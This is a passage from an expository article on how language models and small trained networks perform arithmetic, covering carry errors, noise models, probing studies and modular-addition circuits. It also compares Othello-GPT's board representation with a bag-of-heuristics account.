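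It is also some evidence that Llama doesn't add quite the way Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. If Llama estimated the sum at about 578 and chose the nearest number ending in 2, it would answer 582, which is closer than 572.

### What frontier models get wrong

These models are small, and the sums have only a few digits. For the long additions described at the start, Bie and colleagues also sorted the errors of six models: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Most of the failures came from two kinds of error.

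One kind of error is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555555+123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550+123456, or 5679006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

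The other kind involves close carries. A close carry is a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry from the right, so it only just misses carrying or only just carries. About 20% of columns in random sums are close carries. The researchers found the first wrong digit from the left and counted a close-carry error if that digit was one too high and the column to its right totaled 9, or if it was one too low and the column to its right totaled 10. For 11 + 19 = 30, any answer in the twenties counts, because the model has left out the carry from a column that totals 10.

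Together, the two kinds accounted for 92.4% of errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1, 77.5% by GPT-4o, 62.9% by GPT-5, 60.4% by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55.6% by Gemma 3 27B. Most of these were close carries for Opus and misalignment for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also wrote answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

Misalignment seems to be related to how numbers are split into tokens. Opus and GPT-4o, which use tokens of up to three digits, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use single-digit tokens, typically shifted it by one. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its tokenizer then leaves no shorter token at the end. But the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so three-digit tokens may help as long as all the tokens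 are the same length.

A misaligned answer is hard to explain by missing addition rules. The model has added at least six digits correctly, including their carries, but has paired them with the wrong digits of the other number. The procedure appears sound but applied to the wrong input, perhaps because attention retrieved digits from the wrong position.

### Do carries fail independently?

Close-carry errors could also come from a sound procedure that sometimes slips. Bie and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which a model gets every ordinary column right and fails on each close carry with the same probability $p$. If a sum has $n$ close carries, the chance of a correct answer is

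$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 5% chance of failing at each of 15 close carries, it has a 46% chance of getting the whole sum right. If the chance of failure at each close carry is $p$, the model should get exactly $i$ close carries right before its first mistake with probability $p(1-p)^i$.

To check this, the researchers selected sums, typically about 75 digits long, with exactly 15 close carries. They kept only the answers that were correct or contained a close-carry error, and set $p$ to match each model's overall error rate. They compared the position of the first error with the prediction. The match was often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B. But several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry, where a long lookahead matters least because few columns remain to its right.

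The test used a single value of $n$, so it doesn't show that $p$ stays the same in shorter or longer sums. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found evidence that it doesn't. They tested leading models on three repetitive tasks, without tools: shifting letters along the alphabet, adding numbers, and multiplying strings of operators from quantum mechanics. If each step fails independently at a constant rate $\beta$, the chance of a perfect answer of length $N$ should be $e^{-\beta N}$. Accuracy fell faster than this in all 19 combinations of model and task. A formula in which the error rate grows with length fitted much better:

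$$P(\text{correct}) = e^{-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the initial error rate and $\alpha$ is the factor by which it grows with each extra step. With illustrative values of $\beta_0 = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1.03$, accuracy would be 81% at 50 steps and 15% at 100. If the error rate stayed at 0.001, accuracy would be 90% at 100 steps. Several other formulas fitted about as well, so the results show that accuracy falls faster than a constant error rate allows, but not that it follows this particular formula.

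The two studies are compatible. Each close carry within a 75-digit sum could fail independently with the same probability, and that probability could be higher than in a 20-digit sum. Hou and colleagues counted every wrong answer, whereas Bie and colleagues excluded misaligned answers from this test. Shifting letters involves no carries, so part of the decline must come from a more general difficulty with long, repetitive outputs.

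### Carries as a continuous quantity

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why close carries in particular fail. They gave Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so no error they studied was caused by an earlier one.

The researchers first mapped the model's final-layer activations for the fifth digit of the answer in two dimensions. The points formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. This was expected, because the last layer has to separate the possible outputs. But each cluster also contained separate bands for incoming carries of 0, 1 and 2, so the activations distinguish a 3 that needed no carry from a 3 that did.

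Points with the same column total formed paths between the clusters. If a column's digits add to 11, for example, the model should write 1, 2 or 3 for an incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2. The path for this total runs through the clusters for those three digits in order, and the errors lie mostly in the gaps between them. Wen and colleagues found the same ordering in the original activations, which matters because flattening activations into two dimensions can create misleading patterns.

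Position along a path follows what they call the carry potential, the total to the right of a column measured in units of that column:

$$\Phi_p = \sum_j \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}$$

Here $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right of column $p$. The correct carry is $\Phi_p$ rounded down. In 278+721, the carry potential for the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.09, or 0.99, so the carry is 0. In 278+722, it is 0.9 + 0.10, or 1.00, so the carry is 1.

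In the researchers' noisy-quantization model, the network estimates the carry potential with some random error and then rounds down. If the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard bell curve exceeds $z$. Errors should be common when the carry potential is near a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two. This is what the researchers found. The curve explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors, with $\sigma$ at about 0.05. It also fitted Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B reasonably well, explaining at least 70%.

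In Qwen3-4B, the noise $\sigma$ rose from 0.05 for sums of three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At $\sigma = 0.25$, even a carry potential exactly halfway between two whole numbers should give a wrong carry about 5% of the time.

### Lookahead or noise

The lookahead rule and the noise model both predict errors when the digits in the next column add up to 9, but their predictions otherwise differ. The table shows what each predicts for the hundreds digit when a language model adds two numbers, with $\sigma = 0.05$.

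| Tens digits total | Units digits total | Carry potential | Errors under the lookahead rule | Errors under the noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 9 | 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
| 9 | 10 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 18 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 18 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |

The results for Gemma and Mistral fit the noise model better than the lookahead rule. When the tens digits total 9, the noise model predicts about 69% accuracy if the units carry and about 76% if they don't, averaged over random units digits. The lookahead rule predicts 50% in both cases. The actual accuracy was 77 to 81% with a carry and 71 to 86% without one. The noise model's $\sigma$ comes from a different language model adding three numbers, so this is only a rough check. Sorting the existing answers by their units digits would be a better one.

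The answers from Bie and colleagues' study could also be used to test the lookahead rule against the noise model. In about half of all close carries, the column's digits add up to 9. In most of the rest, they add up to 8 with an incoming carry or 10 without one. The lookahead rule predicts errors only in the first group, while the noise model predicts them in all close carries.

Wen and colleagues had Qwen always choose its highest-scoring token, so its mistakes should be repeatable. What they call "noise" must therefore mostly be an effect of the particular digits, which their formula leaves out. A bag of heuristics could easily produce this effect. If many rough rules for size add up to an estimate of the carry potential, that estimate will be slightly too high for some combinations of digits and slightly too low for others. The pattern of errors suggests an imprecise estimate, but we can't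 tell from it whether a sound procedure or a collection of rules produced that estimate.

### Is the correct carry still there?

Wen and colleagues also argue that the model often retains the correct information when it writes the wrong digit. They trained one probe to read the last digit of the column total from the final layer and another to read the carry potential. When the model's digit didn't fit the two readings, they replaced it with one that did. This raised per-digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of fully correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%.

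With the probes' readings, the method repaired only 30% of the wrong digits. A follow-up test helps to explain why. Computing every digit from the two probes' readings gave 86.7% accuracy per digit. Replacing the probed carry with the true one raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the probed column total with the true one raised it only to 90.5%. By the final layer, the model has good information about the current column, and its main weakness is its information about the carry.

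The researchers also pushed activations along the path from one digit's cluster to the next. In their examples, small pushes corrected errors near the boundary, while changing correct answers took larger pushes. This fits the account, but the researchers intervened just before the output, where pushing activations towards the cluster for 5 should make the model write 5 under almost any theory. Intervening in earlier layers, where the model first combines the columns, would be more informative.

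### When the carry appears

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) traced the order in which information becomes readable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by training a probe at each of the 32 layers, at the last position of prompts such as "Calculate: 147+255 =".

| What the probe reads | Layers |
|---|---|
| Form of the expression, such as a+b or a+a | Near 100% by about layer 14 |
| Whether each column carries | Rising from about layer 14, near 100% by layer 19 |
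| The sum | Rising sharply around layer 16, near 100% from layer 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | High in the last layers, from about layer 25 to 28 |
| The answer as the model's top guess | First reached between layers 23 and 31 |

In the school method, a person works out the carry from the units before the carry from the tens. Yan's probes for the units, tens and hundreds carries peaked in the same order, at about layers 18, 19 and 19 to 20, but the gaps are too small to show that Llama passes a carry from column to column. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B the column total and the carry both became readable quite suddenly at layer 24 of 36. The attention outputs showed the sharpest gains, so attention may collect much of the carry information from the columns to the right.

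Surprisingly, the sum becomes readable before its digits, but this may be due to how the probes were set up. Each probe for the sum only had to choose among ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit. It also had 4,000 examples, while the digit probes had 1,000 and had to work across all three-digit sums. Yan acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational. The order of the layers is compatible with both an algorithm and a bag of heuristics.

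### Products with the wrong tens digit

If noise near a boundary causes carry errors in sums, it should also cause them in multiplication, which also involves adding columns and carrying. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested this on 16,991 products, from one-digit by one-digit up to three-digit by four-digit. The noise model failed for Qwen3.5-2B. On products of two-digit numbers, its best fit had an $R^2$ of −1.74, much worse than predicting the average error rate.

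This may be partly because carries in multiplication are much larger. In 99×99, the tens column contains two products of 81 and a carry of 8 from the units. These total 170, so the next carry is 17. Because carries vary so widely, the error in estimating them may differ across their range.

Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7% of them differed from the correct digit by an even amount. If the wrong digits were chosen at random, 44.4% would. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, by contrast, most errors were off by one (64% and 85%, respectively), as they usually are in addition.

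Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity (whether a number is odd or even) more reliably than exact digits. But a product's parity depends only on its last digit, so parity alone can't explain the tens digit. The model would also need to track something like the product's remainder after division by 4. For example, 47×36 is 1692, which ends in 2 and is divisible by 4. The only two-digit endings that meet both conditions are 12, 32, 52, 72 and 92. A model that had computed these two facts and the product's approximate size might write 1672, which misses the tens digit by 2.

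The last digit and the remainder after division by 4 determine the remainder after division by 20. Feucht and colleagues found neurons with a period of 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a model could plausibly have this information. If Qwen does too, its errors come from incomplete information about the product rather than from noise at a carry. That would fit either a bag of heuristics with reliable rules for some remainders and weak rules for others, or a set of waves in which one is missing or faint. The researchers who studied Qwen looked only at its answers, so there is no evidence yet from inside the model for either explanation.

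The pattern may also be peculiar to a few models.

| Model | Wrong tens digits that match the correct digit in being odd or even | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma were at chance. They were also much less accurate, and Bolton and colleagues suggest they may have been close to guessing on the harder products. But low accuracy doesn't seem to remove the pattern in Qwen3.5-2B. It got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still matched the correct digit in being odd or even.

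## When models do follow an algorithm

The clearest cases of a network following an algorithm come from small models trained from scratch on arithmetic alone. These models are far smaller than Llama or Qwen, with only a few layers, and the set of possible problems is often small enough to test every one. Large models that write out their steps are a different kind of case, because part of the procedure is in the text.

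### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer network on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. They used 113, so 100+50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

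The final network uses the Clock method, adding angles on five circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark later failed to find where GPT-J does the multiplication that this method needs, but in the small network it is visible. For one of the circles, the MLP's output along one direction is roughly

$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

where $w$ is the angle per unit. If the two coefficients were equal, this would be an exact multiple of $\cos(w(a+b))$, the cosine of the summed angle. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas of this kind, and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them. No study of a large language model has come close to this level of detail.

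Knowing the five frequencies also let the researchers follow the algorithm as it developed. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. The Clock circuit then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs barely improved. That performance rose suddenly in the last phase, as the network lost its memorised answers, so accuracy alone would have dated the circuit's formation thousands of passes too late.

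The cause seems to be weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a network's weights. The Clock circuit needs smaller weights than a table of memorised answers, so weight decay pushes the network towards the circuit once both give the right answers on the training pairs. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint never generalised, and those trained with less weight decay took longer. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared.

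### A second method for the same task

Some networks do modular addition without the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on remainders after division by 59 and found that some used a method they named Pizza, because it works inside the circle instead of around its edge.

On a clock face, for example, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3 from the centre, and so does the point halfway between 1 and 5. The numbers 7 and 11 also add up to 6 on a clock, but their halfway point lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs that add up to 6 therefore have their halfway points on one line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line. The network only has to average the two positions and determine which line the result is on.

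The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The halfway point for 1 and 7 is the centre, as it is for 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formula for the score of a candidate answer $c$ reflects this:

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The first factor is zero when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other, so every candidate gets the same score. The Clock formula has only the second factor. When the researchers left one network with a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

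With one circle, that network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, each of which put different pairs of numbers opposite each other, it got 91.4%, and with all six it got 100%. The network adds up the outputs of several unreliable calculations, much as a bag of heuristics would, but each calculation applies the same formula to every pair of numbers.

The method a network learned depended on its design. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while the Pizza mostly requires absolute values, which the MLPs in these networks compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually reduced how much attention could respond to the input, networks switched quite sharply from the Clock to the Pizza.

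Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks represented numbers on circles, and the share was 6 to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of these networks had unusually restricted attention, so the shares may be different for ordinary ones. The researchers did not work out how the others add, so even a tiny network with perfect accuracy on a simple task can use a method that nobody has identified. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different circuits.

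A method can also look messy because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found that networks used nearly every frequency, which suggested a less orderly method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks turn multiplication into addition. For example, after division by 7, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3⁴ leaves 4. Multiplying 2 by 4 can then be done by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶. Both 3⁶ and 8 leave a remainder of 1. When the researchers analysed the networks in terms of these exponents, only a few frequencies mattered. Some of what looks like a bag of heuristics in a large model could also be an orderly method that nobody has found the right terms for.

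### Carrying in small networks

Work on modular addition reveals little about carrying, because the task has no columns. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer network that adds five-digit numbers and writes the answer from left to right. For each digit of the answer, the network adds the two digits in that column and checks whether the column to the right produces a carry. It also checks the next column to the right, in case a carry passes through. It does this one step before writing the digit. Switching off attention at a given step mostly caused errors only in the digit the network was about to write.

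This procedure checks one column further than the lookahead rule that Baeumel and colleagues proposed for large models. It can pass a carry through one column that totals 9, but not through two in a row.

A later study, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), reports small networks without this limit. In 555555555+444444448, every column except the last totals 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units. When the researchers changed only the carry that decides a digit, that digit changed, whereas control swaps had no such effect. Several parts of the network supplied the carry, so no single part was necessary. The researchers did not establish how the network selects the column that decides each digit.

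Models can also carry out the stages of column addition in separate layers. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found that in two-layer networks, the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer then determines which columns need a carry, and the final MLP adds it. Kruthoff reports suggestive evidence of the same arrangement in three language models with 7 billion parameters.

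### Every rule seen, but no general method

However, a network trained only on arithmetic does not always learn an algorithm. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) found that small networks trained on two-digit addition could not add three-digit numbers. Column addition has only 200 rules, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry, and the 10,000 two-digit sums include all of them. A network that had learned those rules and could apply them in any column would also have been able to add three-digit numbers.

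They failed for several reasons, and each one became visible only after Shintani had reduced the one before it by adding suitable training examples.

| Fault | Test sums | Accuracy before and after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in unfamiliar positions, as in 049+007 | Two-digit sums written with three digits | 0.1% to 44.3% |
| Hundreds digit treated as a sign of a carry | Three-digit, no carry into the hundreds | 0% to 3.3% |
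| Correct upper digits joined to wrong lower ones | Three-digit, no carry into the hundreds | 31.0% to 54.1% |
| Tens digit too low without a carry and too high with one | Three-digit, with a carry into the thousands | 66.4% to 82.2% |

The starting networks differed between rows, and the last row comes from a larger one, so the rows are not one continuous series. In the third and fourth rows, the "before" figures are for networks that received different extra training examples.

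The second fault is the most informative. In a two-digit sum, the hundreds digit is 1 if the tens carry and 0 if they don't, so a network can get every training example right by writing the carry in that position. Shintani's networks seem to have learned this shortcut. Training on examples that contradicted it reversed the network's preference for it, while the same amount of extra training on familiar sums did not. The 3.3% understates this repair, because the share of answers with the top two digits right rose from almost zero to 69%, but the lower digits were usually still wrong.

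The first, more basic fault is that the network had learned what to do at particular positions in the text rather than in each column of digits. It got 92% of sums like 49+07 right, but almost none when the same numbers had an extra zero in front.

Shintani trained the networks without weight decay, which Nanda and colleagues had found necessary in their task. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether more pressure towards simple solutions would have produced a general method. Shintani also inferred the faults from answers, logits and attention, and did not trace a complete circuit.

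### An error formula for set procedures

Even a model that follows a correct procedure may make mistakes when the procedure is long. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli propose a formula for how often this happens. They assume that small errors in attention add up over a task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. For a task of length $c$, the chance of a completely correct answer is

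$$a = \frac{\gamma\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

Here $r$ is a noise rate, and $q$ is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong at a step. The functions $\gamma$ and $\Gamma$ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions, and their ratio is the probability that the squares of $q$ random errors add up to less than the threshold. When $q$ is 2, the formula simplifies to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With an illustrative $r$ of 0.001, accuracy stays almost 100% up to 10 digits, then falls to 67% at 30 and 24% at 60.

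The researchers tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with written reasoning switched on. They used about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including reversing lists, multiplying numbers and moving the discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The formula fitted most of the results well. The Tower of Hanoi prompts included a complete algorithm, but accuracy still collapsed on long sequences of moves. Such a collapse can come from errors in carrying out the right method, so it does not show that the model lacks that method.

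The exception was Gemini Pro's erratic accuracy on plain addition, mentioned earlier. To test whether the model was using different methods for different lengths, Raju and Netrapalli wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and required seven steps:

1. Split each number into digits.
2. Reverse both lists.
3. Pair up the digits.
4. Add each pair.
5. Carry from left to right.
6. Reverse the result.
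7. Join the digits into a number.

With this prompt, Gemini Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

The prescribed steps also seem to have helped the other two models. Based on the fitted values, the length at which they got about 60 to 65% of sums right rose from 16 to 24 digits for Gemini Flash and from 16 to 32 for DeepSeek R1.

This is only indirect evidence that Gemini Pro had been switching methods, since the researchers did not compare the methods in its written reasoning at different lengths. The good fit is also weak evidence for their explanation of the errors, because a version in which errors grow with the square root of the length fits about as well overall. With the set steps, Gemini Pro's fitted $q$ was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of ways to go wrong.

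In a separate test that bears more directly on attention, the researchers had Gemini Flash turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, so that every digit had a label for its place. With this method, Flash did better than Pro did with an ordinary prompt. If models often retrieve the wrong digit, as the misaligned sums in Bie and colleagues' study suggest, the labels should help. But the polynomial method also leaves all the carrying to a separate step, which could explain some of the improvement.

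### What writing a step changes

Writing down steps can make a calculation more reliable by reducing what each forward pass has to do. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to multiply in very small written steps. To multiply 5847 by 2, the model writes that 7×2 is 14, records the 4, writes "carry=1" and moves on to the next digit. Each pass only has to look up a product, add a carry or copy a digit.

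The same idea works for long lists of numbers. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), small networks write a running total after each number. The paper shows by construction that a network then needs to attend to only two earlier tokens to produce each new digit, one in the question and one in the previous total.

Second, writing down a result removes small errors. In Wen and colleagues' account of addition, a model's internal estimate of a carry might be 0.97 or 1.04, but once the model has written "1", later steps start from exactly 1. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that this rounding is why models can be perfectly accurate on short tasks. However, if the model writes a wrong digit, later steps start from that digit instead.

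### Carries inside and outside Olmo

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton compares the carries in a model's activations with those in its text. The study uses Olmo-3-7B-Instruct because its developers released versions from three stages of training. The first stage trained the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the second on preferences between answers, and the last used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

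Reinforcement learning hardly changed how well probes could read the carries. At the end of the prompt, they identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the supervised model and 74% in the final one. Always guessing the more common value would have been right 57% of the time. Yan's probes for Llama reached nearly 100%, but they were trained on thousands of examples and Dalton's on fewer than 200, so the lower figures don't show that Olmo represents carries less clearly than Llama does.

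Dalton then tried to change the carry. In 1241+1312=2553, for example, the tens don't carry. Swapping in the carry from 4283+3374, where 8+7 carries, should change the answer to 2653. Dalton first used distributed alignment search, the method Sasaki and colleagues used on quantities with units. Across 64 test pairs, it produced the predicted answer for one (1.6%) in the supervised model and eight (12.5%) in the final one. Copying the activations of the eight tokens before the column's calculation never produced the predicted answer. Pushing activations along the probes' directions had no measurable effect.

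This failure contrasts sharply with the small networks, where changing a carry changed the right digit. Olmo may not use a carry the way column addition does, or the carry may be spread over more positions or layers than the swaps covered. Olmo was also writing out its steps, so it may have read the original carry from its earlier text.

Another experiment makes this last possibility plausible. Dalton stopped the model from attending to the written step that used a carry, and this did no more damage than blocking a random step. Also blocking the step before it, where the carry usually first appears, reduced the final model's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking two random steps reduced it only to 78.6%. The percentages imply a sample of 28 problems, and the intervention also disturbed digits in other columns. Even so, the model seems to have recovered the carry from nearby text when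 that text was available.

Dalton also gave each version of the model written steps from the others. Steps from the final model led to more correct answers than steps from the earlier versions, whichever version received them. A follow-up with 100 shorter sums included answers without any steps.

| Model that answers | No steps | Steps from the supervised model | Steps from the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
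| Supervised | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Final | 98% | 91% | 95% |

On these sums, the final model's written steps were still harmful, though less so than the supervised model's. But on a harder set that included six-digit sums, written steps raised the final model's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. That comparison excludes problems the model never finished answering, including about half of the six-digit sums.

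The shorter sums do show that models follow written steps. In ten cases, both models were right without steps, but the supervised model's steps led to a wrong answer. Given those steps, the supervised model repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final model seven times. These steps clearly affected the answers, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1.

### Narrow data, pressure to generalise and written steps

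Three differences might explain why these cases look more algorithmic than one-pass arithmetic in large models. The small networks were trained only on arithmetic, training pushed some of them toward a general solution, and the large models could store intermediate results as text.

The role of narrow training data is mostly conjecture. A network that only adds can devote all its parts to addition, while a language model must also use them for other tasks. But none of these studies trained the same network with and without other material to see whether its method changed. Some evidence points the other way. Shintani's networks saw only sums and still learned shortcuts, and Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2 models added better when they started from weights trained on ordinary text.

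Pressure to generalise is a better-supported explanation, at least in small networks. Nanda and colleagues varied weight decay and the amount of training data, and both affected when or whether the network generalised. It is unknown whether this explains anything about large models. Language models can't memorise every sum either, but rough rules may predict the sums in ordinary text well enough that training puts little pressure on the model to replace them. Nobody has tested this by varying the pressure while training a large model.

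Researchers have tested written steps most directly in large models, by blocking, replacing and prescribing them. The results show that the content of the steps affects the answer, but they don't show that writing alone makes a model follow an algorithm. Gemini Pro was already reasoning in writing when its accuracy on plain addition was erratic, and the prompt was then changed to prescribe the procedure. Olmo may also depend on the familiar form of the steps and answers. When Dalton asked for the answer's digits from right to left, the order that makes carrying easiest, the final model's accuracy was 57%, compared with 86% on other sums in the usual order.

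## The same dispute outside arithmetic

In 2024, researchers also described a network trained on the board game Othello as a bag of heuristics. Othello is a good comparison for arithmetic because exact rules determine which answers are right. The same is true of street maps and planetary orbits, and other researchers have trained networks from scratch on both.

### A board the model never sees

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then become the player's.

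*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of Othello moves such as C3, C4, D5. The model never receives the board or the rules, but its top choice for the next move is illegal only about 0.01% of the time. Probes could read the contents of each square from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board, which is good evidence that the model uses the board it encodes.

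These first probes had to be small neural networks, because linear ones got more than 20% of squares wrong. The linear probes were trained to classify each square as black, white or empty, but later research found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those categories, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of layer 4, as Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

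### One rule and where it goes wrong

None of this explains how the model turns a list of moves into a board. The group that proposed the bag of heuristics in 2024 looked for an explanation in individual neurons.

Suppose the opponent has a disc on D4, the player to move next has discs on B4 and C4, and the opponent plays A4. The move traps B4 and C4, so all four discs now belong to the opponent. Neuron 421 in layer 1 (counting from layer 0) fires when the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

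The rule is often right, but it doesn't depend on who owns the discs. If B4, C4, D4 and E4 all belong to the player and F4 is empty, the opponent can still play A4 legally by trapping a disc at B5 diagonally against its own disc at C6. No disc in the row changes sides, but the neuron's conditions still hold. When the rule misfired in this way, the researchers found that the model still represented the squares correctly, but only in later layers. They also found that the represented owner of a square often switched back and forth in the early layers, as one would expect if the model adds up many unreliable rules.

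The neuron's rule applies only to those squares, so the model needs other rules for the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. A person would write an algorithm with one rule that covers every location.

The neurons that detect legal moves are more exact. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers looked for neurons that detect these patterns and scored each by F1, which is 1 if the neuron fires exactly when one of its patterns is present. They found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns, or 90.6% under looser criteria. Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. The effect may be this small because several neurons support each move, or because these neurons don't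 matter much.

Singh and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, continued this work with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well ($R^2$ above 0.7). The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the trees' predictions replaced the activations of such neurons, but did much worse when the neurons were removed.

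Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal. They then compared positions with that pattern to positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions with the chosen pattern and 7.9% of the others. This shows that the neurons support the move as their rules describe. But in most positions with the chosen pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms in the model must also support it. The researchers mention one candidate from work by Maar, a mechanism that carries changes of ownership from move to move and doesn't consist of local rules.

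### Many rules at once

Some readers of the 2024 report questioned whether a list of local rules is an alternative to an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also checks one line of squares after another. If a network made all those checks at once, they could look like hundreds of unrelated rules.

Othello-GPT also has to work largely in parallel. A person follows a game by updating the board after every move, which can take 60 steps, one after another. The network has only eight layers, and its full representation of the board appears only in the later ones. When it processes the next move, the early layers have no access to that representation, so they have to use the moves and partial results.

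The objection is fairly strong for choosing moves. A complete set of detectors for the 1,036 patterns would give the right answer on every board, so it would be an algorithm even though its parts are separate. The bag of heuristics better describes how the model computes who owns each disc, since rules like the one for A4 are sometimes wrong and depend on other rules to outweigh them. The two stages also happen partly in order, with some overlap. The model mostly computes the board state by about layer 5 and the legal moves in the last two layers.

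*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) takes a similar middle position. It holds that the model represents the board internally but also relies on brittle heuristics, so the board representation explains only part of its behaviour. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites the 2024 report as evidence that the model's picture of the game is fragmented.

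If the heuristics account is right, the model's rare illegal moves should occur in unusual positions where several rules fail at once. The 2024 group suggested this explanation but left testing it to future work.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

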